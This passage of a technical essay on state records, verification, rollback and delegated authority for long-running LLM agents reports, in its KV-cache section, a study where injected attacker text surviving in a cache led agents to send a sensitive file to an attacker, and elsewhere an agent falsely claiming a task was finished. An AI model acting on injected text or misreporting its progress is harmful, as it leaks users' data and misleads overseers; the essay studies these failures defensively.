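The short prompts probably make the transcript look better than it would over six weeks. The harness never compacted anything, so the agent always had every earlier message in its context. The experiment therefore measures how well an agent acts on a complete record.

### Whether stronger models make the record unnecessary

These results may not matter for long, since models are improving quickly and much of today's harness makes up for their weaknesses. Some evidence from coding supports this view. *Beyond the Model* (2026) compared OpenCode with a minimal harness called mini-SWE-agent on the same programming tasks. OpenCode's advantage was about 6 points with Qwen3-Max but only 2.67 with the stronger Qwen3.7-Max. *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (2026) offers a hypothesis that could explain this, under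 the heading "Post-training ate the harness". It proposes that training now teaches models to choose what to try next, recover from failed steps and decide when to stop, all of which harnesses used to do for them.

The procurement episodes provide the strongest evidence that a good enough model can keep track of a short project by rereading the transcript. With reasoning enabled, DeepSeek V4 Pro, the most capable model that Zhang, Kweon and Han tested, completed all 32 of its 15-step episodes without an error, using only the transcript. A gate could not have improved its score on these tasks. The sample is small, though, and a true success rate of about 89% would also be consistent with it.

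It did so only when the brief stated the rule that each step is performed once. Without that sentence, the same model with reasoning succeeded in 16 of the same 32 episodes. The failures are understandable, because a new request for finished work may well be a new order, and even a very capable model can't work out which convention a company follows unless somebody states it. The rule also has to stay in the model's context. If compaction removed it, DeepSeek would presumably go back to repeating steps.

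Tests on customer-service tasks also support the sceptic less than the coding results do. *LedgerAgent* (Uddin, Saeidi and colleagues, 2026) combines a ledger that stores only what the tools have returned with a gate that checks proposed changes against it. On airline and retail tasks, the two together raised success rates by 12.2 percentage points for GPT-4.1 and 15.5 for the newer GPT-5.2, so the benefit did not shrink with the better model. Reddy and colleagues found that in 43 of 250 airline runs, GPT-5.2 still attempted changes that their gates refused. The gates raised its success rate from 61.2% to 71.6%, but this result comes from a single test, and the true gain could be close to zero.

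Uddin and colleagues' results were also uneven. On telecom tasks, all three models they tested succeeded less often with the ledger, and Kimi K2.5's success rate fell by 14 points. In most of the failures that remained with the ledger, the agent didn't take an action it should have taken, which is an error a gate can't correct. Neither group tested the newest models, which may make fewer of these mistakes.

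Even an accurate model is likely to make an error over a long job. In the ten-step episodes, Qwen3-235B with only the transcript handled 91% of the scored turns correctly but completed only 38% of the episodes without an error. If a better model handled 99% of requests correctly and its errors were independent, it would have a 37% chance of getting through 100 requests without a mistake. A gate with a correct rule and reliable data blocks the forbidden action every time the agent proposes it. Reddy and colleagues point out that this is a different kind of guarantee from a lower error rate. The guarantee is most valuable for actions the company can't undo, such as placing a binding order.

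The record also has uses unrelated to the model's accuracy. The manager may want to check what the company has promised without reading six weeks of messages, and the model that takes over on 10 June needs a way to learn the same thing. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) draws a similar distinction between parts of a harness that make up for a model's weaknesses, which tend to become unnecessary, and parts that provide structure or manage context, which don't obviously depend on how strong the model is. The per-turn instruction seems to belong mostly to the first kind and the stored record to the second. *The Empire, Long Divided, Must Unite* (2026), a comparison of three agent harnesses, found that DeepAgents was removing parts as models improved, while Pi was adding session records and ways to recover from failures so that its agents could get through long runs on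 their own.

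## Writing, checking and correcting the record

A task record helps only while its entries are accurate, and a gate can't make up for wrong ones. An entry can be wrong because the agent wrote something false or because the world has changed since the agent wrote it. The harness therefore needs one procedure for checking new entries and another for retiring outdated ones.

Suppose the sub-agent that collects quotes reports on 3 June that B has quoted 18,400 euros, valid until 9 June. This report is initially only a proposed change to the record. Software or another model then compares it with the quote attached to B's email. If the price and expiry date match, the harness commits the change by adding the entry to the record the agent acts on, and links the entry to the quote. If B later sends a new quote, a new entry supersedes the old one. The old entry stays in the history, but the agent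 no longer acts on it.

Ding and colleagues describe a lifecycle of ten operations: observe, write, validate, organize, retrieve, act, update, forget, audit and roll back. A new entry stays in quarantine until validation confirms that its authority is current and its source trustworthy. Only 87 of the 435 works they cover touch on validation, and most of those filter what the agent retrieves instead of checking entries before admitting them.

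### "Done" according to whom

The sub-agent's statement "I've asked B to hold the price" doesn't prove that it sent an email. An execution receipt from the mail server shows that an email went out, but not that B agreed to anything. If the harness records both as "done", the successor can't tell which kind of evidence it has. The record should therefore keep claims and confirmations in separate fields, so that an agent that finds only a claim can check the sent mail before moving on.

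"Unconfirmed" doesn't mean "not done" either, since a crash can come between sending an order and recording its confirmation.

*Beyond Memory* (2026), a design for committing changes to the record, allows a proposal to be committed, rejected, quarantined or deferred. It also warns against proposals that include the permission they need among their own changes. *AstronOS* (2026) adds a version check. Each output identifies the state it started from, and the software commits the output only if that state is still current. Without this check, a sub-agent working from Monday's record could overwrite a correction the manager made on Tuesday.

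### StructAgent: only a verifier can change the state

*StructAgent* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) applies this separation to an agent that operates a computer through its screen. The agent's state, s = (s_req, s_val, s_ver), holds the requirements of the current subgoal, useful values such as file paths, and verified evidence. For B's quote, these might be "the quote is saved in the purchase folder", the file's location, and the result of a search that found the file.

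Each requirement is PENDING, VERIFIED or INVALIDATED. A planner chooses a subgoal, an actor attempts it, and a verifier decides whether the evidence supports a change of status. The planner and actor cannot change the status directly. The verifier looks at screenshots and can request a read-only check, for example of a file's contents or a spreadsheet's cells. A clear result from that check overrides the verifier's conclusion from the screenshots.

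When the planner declares the whole task done, a separate auditor that can't see the planner's reasoning looks for grounds to reject the claim. In one task, the agent had to enter the host cities of 21 conferences in a spreadsheet. It claimed to have finished after eight, the auditor rejected the claim, and the agent went on to fill in all 21.

These are success rates on OSWorld-Verified, a benchmark of desktop tasks, from Wu and colleagues' own runs:

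| Model | Model alone | Best other harness | StructAgent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 27.0% | 43.3% | 46.9% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 31.6% | 60.2% | 62.2% |
| MiniMax-M3 | 75.2% | not tested | 78.9% |

Other harnesses, which don't reserve updates for a verifier, got most of the same gain over the bare model. StructAgent beat them by two to four points, based on a single run of each. Its lead was about one point on web tasks from Mind2Web.

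The closest thing to an ablation of the state is a test of the verifier on 354 finished runs, judged against the benchmark's own checker. The verifier recognised 81% of the tasks the agent had completed, with an F1 of 0.76, compared with 67% and 0.70 for a verifier that saw only screenshots. VERIFIED is better evidence than the agent's own claim, but the verifier's recall and F1 imply a precision of about 72%, so more than a quarter of the tasks it passed as complete had failed.

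In 100 cases where the two verifiers disagreed before the end of a task, the one with structured checks was right in 63 and the screenshot-only one in 31. When the screenshot-only verifier was right, it was usually because a structured check had read outdated data or matched something that only resembled success. In an audit of 83 failed runs, Wu and colleagues blamed the verifier for 30%. Some verification errors occurred because a later action had undone progress that the record still marked as verified.

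StructAgent also averaged 76% on Minecraft tasks, compared with a published 59% for an earlier agent, Optimus-1. An ablation on Minecraft varied how the agent looks up plans. On 17 tasks involving iron items, the agent succeeded in none when it consulted similar past runs first, and in 11 when it also always consulted a store of recipes. This result shows how much a correct plan matters, but the ablation doesn't test the verified state.

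### FlowState: old entries stay and new ones link to them

StructAgent's state mainly serves the current task. *FlowState* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) keeps entries across a series of requests, so that the agent can reopen an old decision and the evidence behind it. Each entry has one of five types. Preferences come from the user, knowledge consists of tool results, and attributes are properties drawn from those results. Judgements are the agent's own assessments, and artifacts are things it has produced, such as code. B's quote would be knowledge, its price an attribute, and "B is the better choice" a judgement.

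Entries link to one another through four relations: supports, derives, follows and supersedes. The model always sees an index with an identifier and a short summary for every old entry, and it opens the full entries it needs. It can edit only entries from the current request, so it corrects an older entry by adding a new one that supersedes it.

In Li and colleagues' illustration, a user has booked hotel A for $200 and wants to reconsider if hotel B becomes cheaper. B's price drops to $160. The agent opens the record of the old decision, follows a link to the cancellation terms and finds an $80 fee. Switching would cost $240 in total, so the agent keeps the booking at A.

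FlowState's software checks only the form of an update, such as whether an identifier is new and the linked entries exist. An entry stating that B has confirmed delivery by 20 June would pass if it linked to any real entry, even one unrelated to delivery. Someone could discover the mistake later by following the link, whereas StructAgent's verifier is designed to catch such mistakes before the commit.

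With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, FlowState raised the success rate on τ³-Bench's airline tasks from 58% to 78% and on its retail tasks from 73.7% to 81.6%, compared with rereading the full transcript. It used 61% and 22% fewer tokens. On MemoryArena, whose later subtasks depend on earlier ones, success rose by an average of 4.55 percentage points across four areas. The agent still failed nearly all the shopping and travel tasks, though it got many more of their subtasks right. Li and colleagues ran their ablations on those two areas:

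| Version | Shopping tasks completed (of 150) | Shopping subtasks correct | Travel tasks completed (of 270) | Travel subtasks correct | Tokens, both areas |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full FlowState | 8 | 42.9% | 2 | 12.6% | 174 million |
| All old entries fully visible | 5 | 44.7% | 1 | 9.4% | 276 million |
| Entries written by fixed rules at the end of each request | 0 | 32.1% | 0 | 9.2% | 162 million |

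Few tasks were completed, so the subtask figures are more informative. They suggest that writing entries during the work is better than reconstructing them afterwards. Opening entries only when needed mainly saved tokens, though it also improved accuracy in travel but not in shopping. The version with fixed rules also removed the typed entries and "supersedes" links that the model normally writes. Because that version changed several things at once, the ablations don't show what those features contribute on their own.

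### State-Aware Runtime: a general division of labour

*State-Aware Runtime for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, turns the same idea into a general framework. It separates the official record, called canonical state, from the limited view of it that the model reads. Everything the model outputs is a proposal, which only the runtime, the software around the model, can commit. The August version adds a step before the commit, in which a simulator predicts the consequences of several candidate actions and evaluators rank them. After acting, the system compares the prediction with what happened. A forecast that B will accept a lower price would therefore stay separate from the record of B's actual price.

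The paper offers a vocabulary and a research agenda, while StructAgent and FlowState are designs with reported results. *Mnemosyne* (2026) uses a similar division and adds a rule that messages to the outside world enter an outbox only after the commit, so the agent can't send anything that isn't in the log.

### Retiring facts that have changed

Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *TEPA*, studied what happens when a true entry becomes false. Every entry in their system has a key, which identifies what it is about, and a value. Two entries conflict if they have the same key but different values. TEPA counts the observations that support an entry, s, and those that contradict it, f, and estimates how likely the entry is to be valid:

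q = (s + 1) / (s + f + 2)

It retires the entry if q falls below 0.3 after at least five observations. By this rule alone, an entry with ten supporting observations would survive 24 contradictions. A second rule therefore retires the entry if there are at least three recent outcomes and fewer than 34% of them support it. A retired entry moves to an archive that ordinary retrieval doesn't search.

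In the main test, a program worked through 160 tasks in four phases and had to choose the right tool for each. In the third phase, the tool that had worked before stopped being the right one. These are the success rates in that phase, averaged over 50 runs:

| Memory | Success after the reversal |
|---|---|
| None | 30.9% |
| Append-only (keeps every entry active) | 21.0% |
| TEPA | 95.0% |
| TEPA without retirement | 21.1% |

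Append-only memory did worse than no memory because it kept steering the program towards the old tool. TEPA lost its whole advantage when it could no longer retire entries. A version of the test that used real files gave nearly the same results: 20.3% for append-only memory, 29.8% for no memory and 95.0% for TEPA. TEPA's remaining errors came mostly from the first few tasks after the change, before it had enough contradictions to retire the old entry.

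Zhou and colleagues also give a condition under which memory does more harm than good: ξη > b, where ξ is the probability that the system retrieves an outdated entry, η is the probability that the agent then follows it, and b is the benefit of the memories that are still correct. If the system retrieves an outdated entry half the time and the agent follows it in 60% of those cases, the correct memories have to add more than 30 percentage points for memory to be better than none.

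Fixed programs chose the tools in these tests, with no language model involved, so the figures show how the memory rules behave but don't predict how often a real agent would fail. *When Retrieval Is Not Enough* (Poikarayil, Babu and colleagues, 2026) reports a related effect in a small language model, Qwen2.5-7B. The model's accuracy fell from 45% to 32% as it received more retrieved text, even though that text always included the newest statement. Most errors occurred when the text also included an obsolete version of that statement.

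When Zhou and colleagues tested DeepSeek-V4-Flash on questions about updated facts, it scored 89.0% with TEPA, 58.3% with append-only memory, and 89.0% when the newest value replaced each old one. Replacement had scored only 21.0% in the tool test, because it stored a new value only after the program had succeeded with it. TEPA's counting is therefore useful when the agent has to infer a change from failures, but replacing the old price is enough if B sends a new quote.

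When users' preferences changed, TEPA's best version did no better overall than having no memory. On a very long history, TEPA answered no questions correctly, while append-only memory answered 35% correctly. TEPA also depends on correct keys, and its success rate in the tool test fell to 77.7% when 20% of them were wrong. In the office purchase, "B's price" and "revised offer for the chairs" must map to the same key, or both prices stay active.

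Overwriting the old value causes different problems. *AMBER* (2026) found that an agent with overwriting memory repeated a rejected action 1.95 times on average, compared with 1.29 for one that only added to its memory. *MoM* (2026) points out that overwriting leaves the memory unable to recover from a wrong update. These findings are compatible with Zhou and colleagues' result if the system stores everything but keeps retired entries out of the agent's current view, as *What Should an Agent Forget?* (2026) proposes.

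### Five invariants

An invariant is a property that every permitted change must preserve. Ding and colleagues propose five for persistent state:

| Invariant | Requirement | A violation in the office purchase |
|---|---|---|
| Authority monotonicity | An entry can influence an action only under current authority, which may narrow but never silently widen again | On 2 July the agent orders lamps under the budget that ended on 30 June |
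| Scope non-expansion | No change silently widens where or for whom an entry applies | A summary turns "the design team wants standing desks" into "the company wants standing desks" |
| Deletion propagation | Deleting an entry also removes it from summaries, indexes and other copies | The agent deletes supplier A's confidential discount, but the comparison still contains it |
| Provenance preservation | Shortening or merging entries keeps enough of their sources to check them | A summary combines B's stated price with the agent's guess about delivery and names no source for either |
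| Rollback traceability | Every action links back to the entries that justified it | B's price proves wrong, and nobody can tell which emails relied on it |

The harness should check authority both when it accepts an entry into the record and when the agent acts on that entry, because permission may end in between. It also has to record the link needed for rollback at the time of the action, since nobody can reliably reconstruct it afterwards.

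Deleting records conflicts with keeping a history. In FlowState, the agent can't delete entries from earlier requests, which helps with later corrections but would be a problem if supplier A asked the company to erase the supplier's terms. Ding and colleagues report that this conflict is unresolved.

### False entries and the cost of checking

A record can satisfy all five invariants and still be false. Someone may also poison it by getting false text into an entry during an ordinary exchange. The agent might not act on that entry until weeks later, when filtering the current input no longer helps. Quarantine and clear provenance reduce the risk, especially if what an entry can change depends on its source. For example, a supplier's email may update that supplier's price, but the company should confirm new bank details through another channel. The same limit should apply to retiring entries,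 or repeated false claims could push out a true one.

Comparing keys takes almost no computing time. In a test with a million updates, TEPA took about half a millisecond per 1,000. StructAgent's checks need extra model calls after the actor's turns, at the end of each subgoal and before the task closes. Mistaken rejections can also make the agent repeat finished work. Some checks take up other people's time, as when the agent asks B to confirm a price. It makes sense for the agent to accept a day-old price for a rough comparison but confirm it before placing a binding order.

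### A quote that expires

B's quote of 3 June, for 18,400 euros, was valid until 9 June, and the harness checked it correctly when it arrived. The manager chose B on 11 June, after the quote had expired. The record still marked the price as verified, so the agent prepared an order at that price.

When a recorded quote expires, nobody sends a message, so nothing contradicts the entry. TEPA's counts would not change, and StructAgent's status would stay VERIFIED until something prompted another check. In FlowState, the index summary could omit the expiry date even if the full entry included it.

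The harness can catch an expired quote by storing the expiry date in a separate field and comparing it with the clock whenever the agent uses the entry. The note "Verified on 3 June" remains accurate, but the software now also reports that the quote has expired. The expiry date won't show whether B withdrew the quote early, so the agent should also confirm with B before placing any binding order.

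On the morning of 12 June, B replies with a new price of 19,600 euros. The harness adds an entry that supersedes the old one and follows the old entry's links to everything based on 18,400 euros. Supplier A had quoted 19,200, so B was 800 euros cheaper and is now 400 euros more expensive. The comparison, the draft order to B and the draft email rejecting A all need to be reviewed, and the company still owes A an answer that day. Whether the manager's decision still permits an order at the higher price depends on exactly what they approved.

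The price could change again between B's reply and the order, so the order should state the price and quote it relies on. B can then refuse the order if they no longer apply. *Beyond Approved Actions* (2026) describes software that similarly attaches to a request the conditions that must still hold when it arrives.

If B's first quote had been valid until 19 June, replacing it with the 19,600 from B's reply of 12 June would erase the company's evidence that B had promised to keep the original price. In that case, the harness should keep both entries and mark them as in conflict, and the agent should ask B to honour the original quote.

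## Branching plans and undone work

The purchasing agent has been working on two plans and can carry out only one. Dropping the plan to buy from A takes a single change to the record, but the agent took some actions under that plan outside its own system. Suppose that on 5 June it asked A to reserve 40 chairs, in case the manager chose A. A agreed on the condition that, if the company decides not to buy the chairs, it must cancel by the end of Friday 12 June or pay 600 euros.

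### How branches arise

Alternative plans, like the two suppliers, are the most obvious source of branches. Parallel sub-agents also create them, because each starts from a copy of the same record and then works independently. So does a person who copies a session to try a different instruction. Retrying from a checkpoint, a saved copy of the agent's state, creates an unintended branch alongside the failed attempt, which may already have sent an email.

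Several systems manage branches with ideas from version control, the software programmers use to keep parallel versions of their code. *Context Branching for LLM Conversations* (2025) saves fixed checkpoints of a conversation. Branches share the history up to a checkpoint and can't affect each other afterwards, but the user can choose messages to carry from one to another. *Git Context Controller* (2025) instead gives the agent commands for saving a milestone, starting a branch, merging it into the main plan and looking up earlier work.

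*Fork, Explore, Commit* (2026) works at the operating-system level. It freezes the parent state and gives each branch its own layer of file changes. When the first branch commits, the system applies its changes to the parent and invalidates the other branches. This avoids merging and suits a coding agent that tries three fixes and keeps the first one that passes the tests. But branch A's reservation isn't in any file layer, so discarding the branch would leave the chairs reserved and the agent unaware of the reservation.

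### What a branch record contains

A branch needs a record of its own, separate from the statuses of the steps within it. This is how the two records might look on the evening of 11 June, if the manager chose B on price:

| Field | Branch A | Branch B |
|---|---|---|
| Parent state | The shared record of 4 June | The shared record of 4 June |
| Assumptions | A charges 19,200 euros and has the chairs in stock | B charges 18,400 euros |
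| Owner | The purchasing agent | The purchasing agent |
| Status | Dropped, not closed | Chosen, no order placed |
| Outside effects | 40 chairs reserved; cancel by 12 June or pay 600 euros | None |
| Reason | Dropped because B was 800 euros cheaper | Chosen because B was 800 euros cheaper |

A branch's status shows whether it has been dropped or closed. The agent drops a branch when it stops pursuing that plan, but can close the branch only when nothing it did outside the system under that plan still needs attention. If the record shows that the agent dropped plan A because plan B was cheaper, software can flag that decision for review when B's price rises.

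The promise to answer A appears in neither column, because the agent made it before the branches split and it belongs to the parent.

### Three kinds of undoing

Taking an agent back to Thursday could mean restoring its internal state, its files or the outside world. The harness can restore internal state, such as the transcript, the agent's memory and its task record. It can also restore files, but this takes a saved copy or a separate layer of changes, because deleting a message about an edit doesn't reverse the edit. It can't restore the outside world, and can only compensate for an action there by taking another, such as cancelling an order for chairs.

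Restoring internal state can make compensation harder. If the harness returns everything to the 4 June checkpoint, it erases the record of the reservation without cancelling the reservation itself. The harness therefore has to keep its records of outside effects, money spent and open commitments in a store that a rollback doesn't change. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) recommends this for approvals too, because an agent that retries or replans may otherwise use the same approval several times. It also recommends recording, for each rollback, which snapshots the harness restored and which side effects had already happened.

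### Deleted text that stays in the model's cache

Even internal state can be hard to restore completely. When a model reads text, it computes numbers called keys and values for each token and uses them as it writes. Servers often keep these numbers in a KV cache so the model doesn't have to process the same text again. If an application deletes a rejected branch from the transcript but continues with the old cache, the deleted text still affects what the model writes.

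Zhang and Yang (2026), in *Aborted but Not Forgotten*, tested whether this changes what an agent does. Their agent had to send a sensitive file that its task allowed only the finance desk to receive. A branch that the application had rejected named another recipient, controlled by an attacker. The researchers gave the model the same final request with two different caches, one left over from the rejected branch and one rebuilt from the cleaned transcript. They tested 63 cases, combining seven open-weight models, three routes for the attacker's text and three strengths of wording.

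The agent sent the file to the attacker in 25 of the 63 cases with the leftover cache and in none with the rebuilt cache. The request never contained the attacker's name. When the researchers replaced only the attacker's words in the rejected branch with neutral text of the same length, all 25 failures disappeared, so the content of the deleted text caused them, not the length of the cache.

The 25 cases don't show how often this happens in practice, because the researchers constructed the grid. Three of the smaller models account for 24 of the 25, and another three models never sent the file to the attacker. Even text that only stated a recipient, without any command, caused 7 failures in 21 cases.

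The fault can occur only if the serving session keeps its cache after the application rejects the branch. This happens when developers pass the same cache object from one turn to the next to save time. Many servers are not affected because their caches reuse stored numbers only for text that is in the new request. Zhang and Yang could not determine how commercial providers' hidden caches behave. For those, Shah and Kathrotia suggest noting in the rollback record that the cache is unknown and resending the full prompt without relying on state held by the server.

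Zhang and Yang repeated the test on five of the models with LangGraph, a popular framework for building agents that has its own rollback function. LangGraph removed the rejected branch from the transcript correctly, but with a retained cache the file still went to the attacker in 25 of 45 cases. A developer could easily miss the problem because neither part was broken on its own, and LangGraph doesn't guarantee that it resets the model's cache. Telling the model to distrust rejected content reduced the failures only to 14 of 45. Rebuilding the cache, cutting it back to the point before the branch, and restoring a copy saved at that point each eliminated every failure in the cases where the researchers tried it.

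### Sagas and compensation

Database researchers were working on how to undo long jobs in the 1980s. A database transaction is a group of changes that takes effect completely or not at all. The database usually guarantees this by locking the data until the transaction ends, so a transaction that lasts for hours can hold up everyone else. Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987), in *SAGAS*, proposed splitting such a job into short transactions, T1 to Tn, each of which commits as soon as it finishes. The programmer supplies a compensating transaction, Ci, for each step that might need undoing. The system then guarantees one of two sequences:

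T1, T2, …, Tn

T1, T2, …, Tj, Cj, …, C2, C1

Either the whole job finishes, or the system compensates for the completed steps in reverse order. They called such a job a saga.

Compensation reverses what a step meant, but doesn't always restore the old data. In Garcia-Molina and Salem's example, a step reserves a seat on a flight. The compensating step can't write back the earlier number of reservations, because other passengers may have booked or cancelled since then, so it subtracts one from the current number. Similarly, cancelling the 40 chairs doesn't return A to the situation of 5 June, because A may have turned away another customer in the meantime.

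An agent may have to compensate for a step that was reasonable when it took it. *A Formal Approach to Recovery by Compensating Transactions* (1990) covers transactions that were correct as far as the system could tell but later became wrong for outside reasons. Reserving the chairs was sensible on 5 June and became unwanted only when the manager chose B.

Sagas can also fork into parallel processes. The system must then undo a child's steps before any steps the parent took before the fork. But the order doesn't depend on which step read another's results. If T2 used data that T1 wrote in a parallel process, compensating for T1 doesn't require compensating for T2. This is a weakness for agents, whose branches often share information. If the agent had emailed B "A is holding 40 chairs for us" to get a better price, cancelling the reservation with A would make that statement false. The harness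 could find the email only if it had recorded what the email was based on.

A compensating step can also fail. Running it again may produce the same error, so Garcia-Molina and Salem suggest either running alternative code or having a person fix the problem. They admit that relying on a person is inelegant, but a saga holds no locks while it waits.

In a classic saga, programmers write the compensating steps in advance. A language-model agent chooses many of its steps as it goes, so a person or program has to work out how to undo them. *SagaLLM* (2025) stores the inputs, outputs and context of each operation, and uses a dependency graph to order the compensations when a whole workflow fails. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) criticizes SagaLLM for relying on a language model to find the right compensating operation and its inputs, because the model might make up either one. The purchasing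 agent can reduce this risk by recording how to cancel when it makes the reservation, including A's reference number, the address for cancellations and the deadline, so that nobody has to reconstruct these details from old emails on 12 June.

### Durable execution and repeated requests

A saga is useful after a crash only if the system still has a record of the steps it completed. Durable execution saves a program's progress as it runs, so that a restarted program can continue from a saved point. Restate, a company that sells such a system, gives the example of a program that books a flight, a car and a hotel. The program adds a cancellation to a list for each step. If the hotel is full, the program runs the cancellations in reverse order.

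According to Cloudflare's developer documentation for long-running agents, stored state, database tables, scheduled tasks and checkpoints survive a restart on its platform, but variables in memory, running timers and unfinished network requests don't. A reminder to cancel the chairs would be lost in a restart if it were only a timer in memory, whereas a scheduled task would still wake the agent on 12 June. Developers decide how an agent on the platform should recover, because continuing from a checkpoint may be right for a calculation but wrong for a payment.

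The usual protection against paying twice is an idempotency key, an identifier that the program sends with a request. If the server receives the same key again, it doesn't carry out the request a second time. *ACRFence* (2026) points out that this assumes the program sends the same request after a restart. An agent restarted from a checkpoint may word the request slightly differently, and the server may then treat it as new and charge the company again. The paper proposes recording every irreversible effect and making the restored agent either replay what happened or explicitly start a fork. For the office purchase, the harness should create the key for "order the chairs from B" before the model writes the order, and store it where a rollback can't remove it. A second attempt will then carry the same key, however the model words it.

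### Holding actions back until a branch is chosen

An agent has less to compensate for if it doesn't act too early. *Agentic Transaction* (2026) treats a whole task as one unit, which commits only if it meets the task's conditions. Otherwise, the system rolls back or compensates for the intermediate effects. *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) presents a system based on a similar idea. It makes file changes in a temporary copy, holds outgoing messages in an outbox, and tracks which results each action depends on. When the task is ready, Cordon checks the changes, messages and dependencies together, then either applies the changes and sends the messages or discards both.

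Chen and colleagues tested Cordon on 45 workflows in which a harmful act emerged from several steps. For example, an agent might read a log containing a password-like key, summarise the log and send the summary to colleagues. An unprotected agent carried out the harmful act in all 45 workflows. Stand-ins for nine kinds of existing defence, each tested on five workflows, stopped 14 of the acts, noticed another five only afterwards and missed 26. Cordon stopped all 45 in time, and on two ordinary benchmarks the agent completed about as many tasks with it as without it. The result is good evidence that checking a task as a whole catches things that step-by-step checks miss. The size of the difference may not carry over to other work, because the researchers designed the workflows around the kind of risk Cordon targets and tested each kind of existing defence on so few.

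Cordon also passed all 15 of its checks on resuming work after a rollback, though these came from only five scripted failures. After a crash, Cordon flags any partly completed step for manual review, and it doesn't resend a message that may already have gone out unless there is evidence that the first attempt failed.

An outbox can't replace compensation in a job like the office purchase, because the agent often needs a reply before it can continue. If the agent had held back the email to A until the manager chose a supplier, it would have had no reservation. The agent can keep the final order in an outbox, but it has to send reservation requests and questions while both branches are still open.

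### The surviving duty and the double budget

On 11 June the manager chooses B, and the agent drops branch A. In the notation for commitments, the reservation created C(company, supplier A, company decides not to buy from A, cancel by 12 June). Choosing B makes the antecedent true, so the company now owes A a cancellation by 12 June. A harness that deletes a branch's tasks along with its plan would delete the cancellation task just when the company became obliged to carry it out.

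The budget causes a different problem. Both branches started from a record that showed 20,000 euros available, so a 19,200-euro order in branch A and an 18,400-euro order in branch B each fit the budget. If two sub-agents each place their order, or if the agent places one and then retries from a checkpoint that doesn't record it, the company spends 37,600 euros. A gate that reads only its own branch's copy of the record would allow both orders.

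The remedy is to keep one budget ledger outside the branches. Before any action that might cost money, a branch must place a hold on the amount, and the ledger rejects the hold if too little remains. The ledger must check the balance and record the hold in one operation, or two branches could still claim the same money. The reservation with A needs a hold of 600 euros for the possible fee until A confirms the cancellation.

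### Merging the branches

Merging two sets of notes is fairly easy, but a merge also has to deal with what each branch did and what it cost. One workable procedure has seven steps:

1. Pause all new outside actions on both branches.
2. List each branch's outside effects, and check any action that has no execution receipt with the other party.
3. Copy every open commitment into the shared record, including those from the dropped branch.
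4. Check whether the assumptions and the reason for the choice still hold.
5. Add up all spending and all holds across the branches, and compare the total with the budget.
6. Copy useful facts with their sources into the shared record, and mark any that conflict.
7. Carry out the remaining actions in an order that respects the budget and the deadlines, and close the dropped branch when nothing from it is still open.

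When B's new price arrives on the morning of 12 June, the merge stops at the fourth step because the recorded reason for dropping A no longer holds. Software can detect this, but the manager has to decide whether B is still the better choice. The agent should also tell the manager that free cancellation ends that evening.

If the manager goes back to A, the agent keeps the reservation and deletes the draft order to B. If the manager stays with B, the agent finds another problem at the fifth step. The order would cost 19,600 euros, and the 600 euros held for A's fee would bring the total to 20,200, which is 200 over budget. The agent therefore has to cancel with A before it orders from B. To avoid losing both suppliers, it should get B to confirm in writing that the new price is firm before it cancels. At the old price of 18,400 euros, it could have ordered from B either before or after cancelling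 with A.

The agent can cancel the chairs and give A its promised answer in the same email, but it should record the two duties separately. "We have chosen another supplier" answers A's quote, but the cancellation may also need the reservation number. If A hasn't confirmed the cancellation by the evening, the 600 euros stay on hold, and the agent can't place the order with B unless the manager raises the budget.

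### Conflicts that need a person

Software can settle a merge conflict when the right answer follows from a rule and reliable data. It can add up the money, reject an expired quote, recognise two requests with the same key and prefer a supplier's newer price. A person has to decide when the branches involve different goals, such as a lower price and faster delivery, or when undoing something would cost more than the agent may spend.

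If both branches have already placed an order, a merge can't just keep one and drop the other, because the company has a binding agreement with each supplier. The manager has to decide which supplier to ask for a release and what to offer in return. The manager also has to decide what to do when nobody can confirm the outcome of an action in time. If neither the sent mail nor the supplier can show whether an order went through, the manager has to choose between sending it again, which risks a second delivery, and not resending it, which risks having no chairs.

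The manager may not be available when the agent needs a decision. On 12 June the agent can ask A to extend the free cancellation until Monday. If A refuses, the agent has to choose between paying 600 euros to keep the option and cancelling chairs that the manager may want. The manager could have settled this on 5 June by telling the agent what to do if no decision came in time, and the branch record could have stored that instruction next to the deadline.

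## Recording delegated authority

The manager could have told the agent on 5 June what to do about the reservation if no decision came in time. The agent could then have acted on 12 June without asking. Such an instruction is a grant of delegated authority. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026), a survey of research on what agents may access and do, distinguishes a grant from an approval, which is an explicit confirmation that permits a sensitive operation or widens the grant. In the office purchase, the 20,000-euro budget is a grant and the manager's yes to an order is an approval. The agent needs both before it can order.

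### What a grant contains

A usable record of a grant has seven fields. The table shows the manager's grant to the purchasing agent and the narrower one that the agent gives its sub-agent:

| Field | Manager to purchasing agent | Purchasing agent to sub-agent |
|---|---|---|
| Principal | The company, through the manager | The company, through the purchasing agent |
| Holder | The purchasing agent | The sub-agent that collects quotes |
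| Permitted action | Buy office equipment, once the manager approves the order | Ask suppliers A and B for quotes |
| Limits | 20,000 euros in total | No spending, no accepting of quotes |
| Expiry | End of 30 June | End of 5 June, or earlier if both quotes are in |
| Right to delegate further | Collecting quotes only | None |
| Means of revocation | The manager withdraws it in the purchasing portal | The manager or the purchasing agent withdraws it |

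Most managers would state such a grant in a sentence or two and leave out the last two fields. In *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, South, Marro and colleagues (2025) argue that plain language is convenient for stating limits but too unreliable for enforcing them. People and models can read a term like "sensitive data" differently, and malicious text can mislead a model about what it may do. South and colleagues recommend starting with limits on resources, such as files, accounts and websites, because ordinary software can check a request against a list. Limits on tasks are harder to check because a task like "compare the suppliers" has no fixed set of operations.

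South and colleagues propose a workflow in which the user writes the limit in plain words, a model translates it into a formal rule, and the user reviews the rule before it takes effect. The review matters because translating the limit means settling questions the user may not have considered, such as whether a coffee machine is office equipment. They leave for later work the question of how accurately models translate such limits.

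They also propose a way to prove a grant to outsiders. Supplier B can't see the company's records, so the agent would present three linked tokens, pieces of data that B's software can verify. One identifies the person and another identifies the agent. The person signs the third, a delegation token, which refers to the other two and specifies what the agent may do. It can also include an expiry time and an address where B can check whether the person has revoked it. The design extends OAuth 2.0 and OpenID Connect, standards that many websites already use to let one service act on a user's account at another.

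### Able, allowed and obliged

An agent is able to place an order if it has a working login to the purchasing portal. It is allowed to place the order if a current grant covers it. It is obliged to do so only if a commitment or an assigned step requires it. These can come apart in almost any combination:

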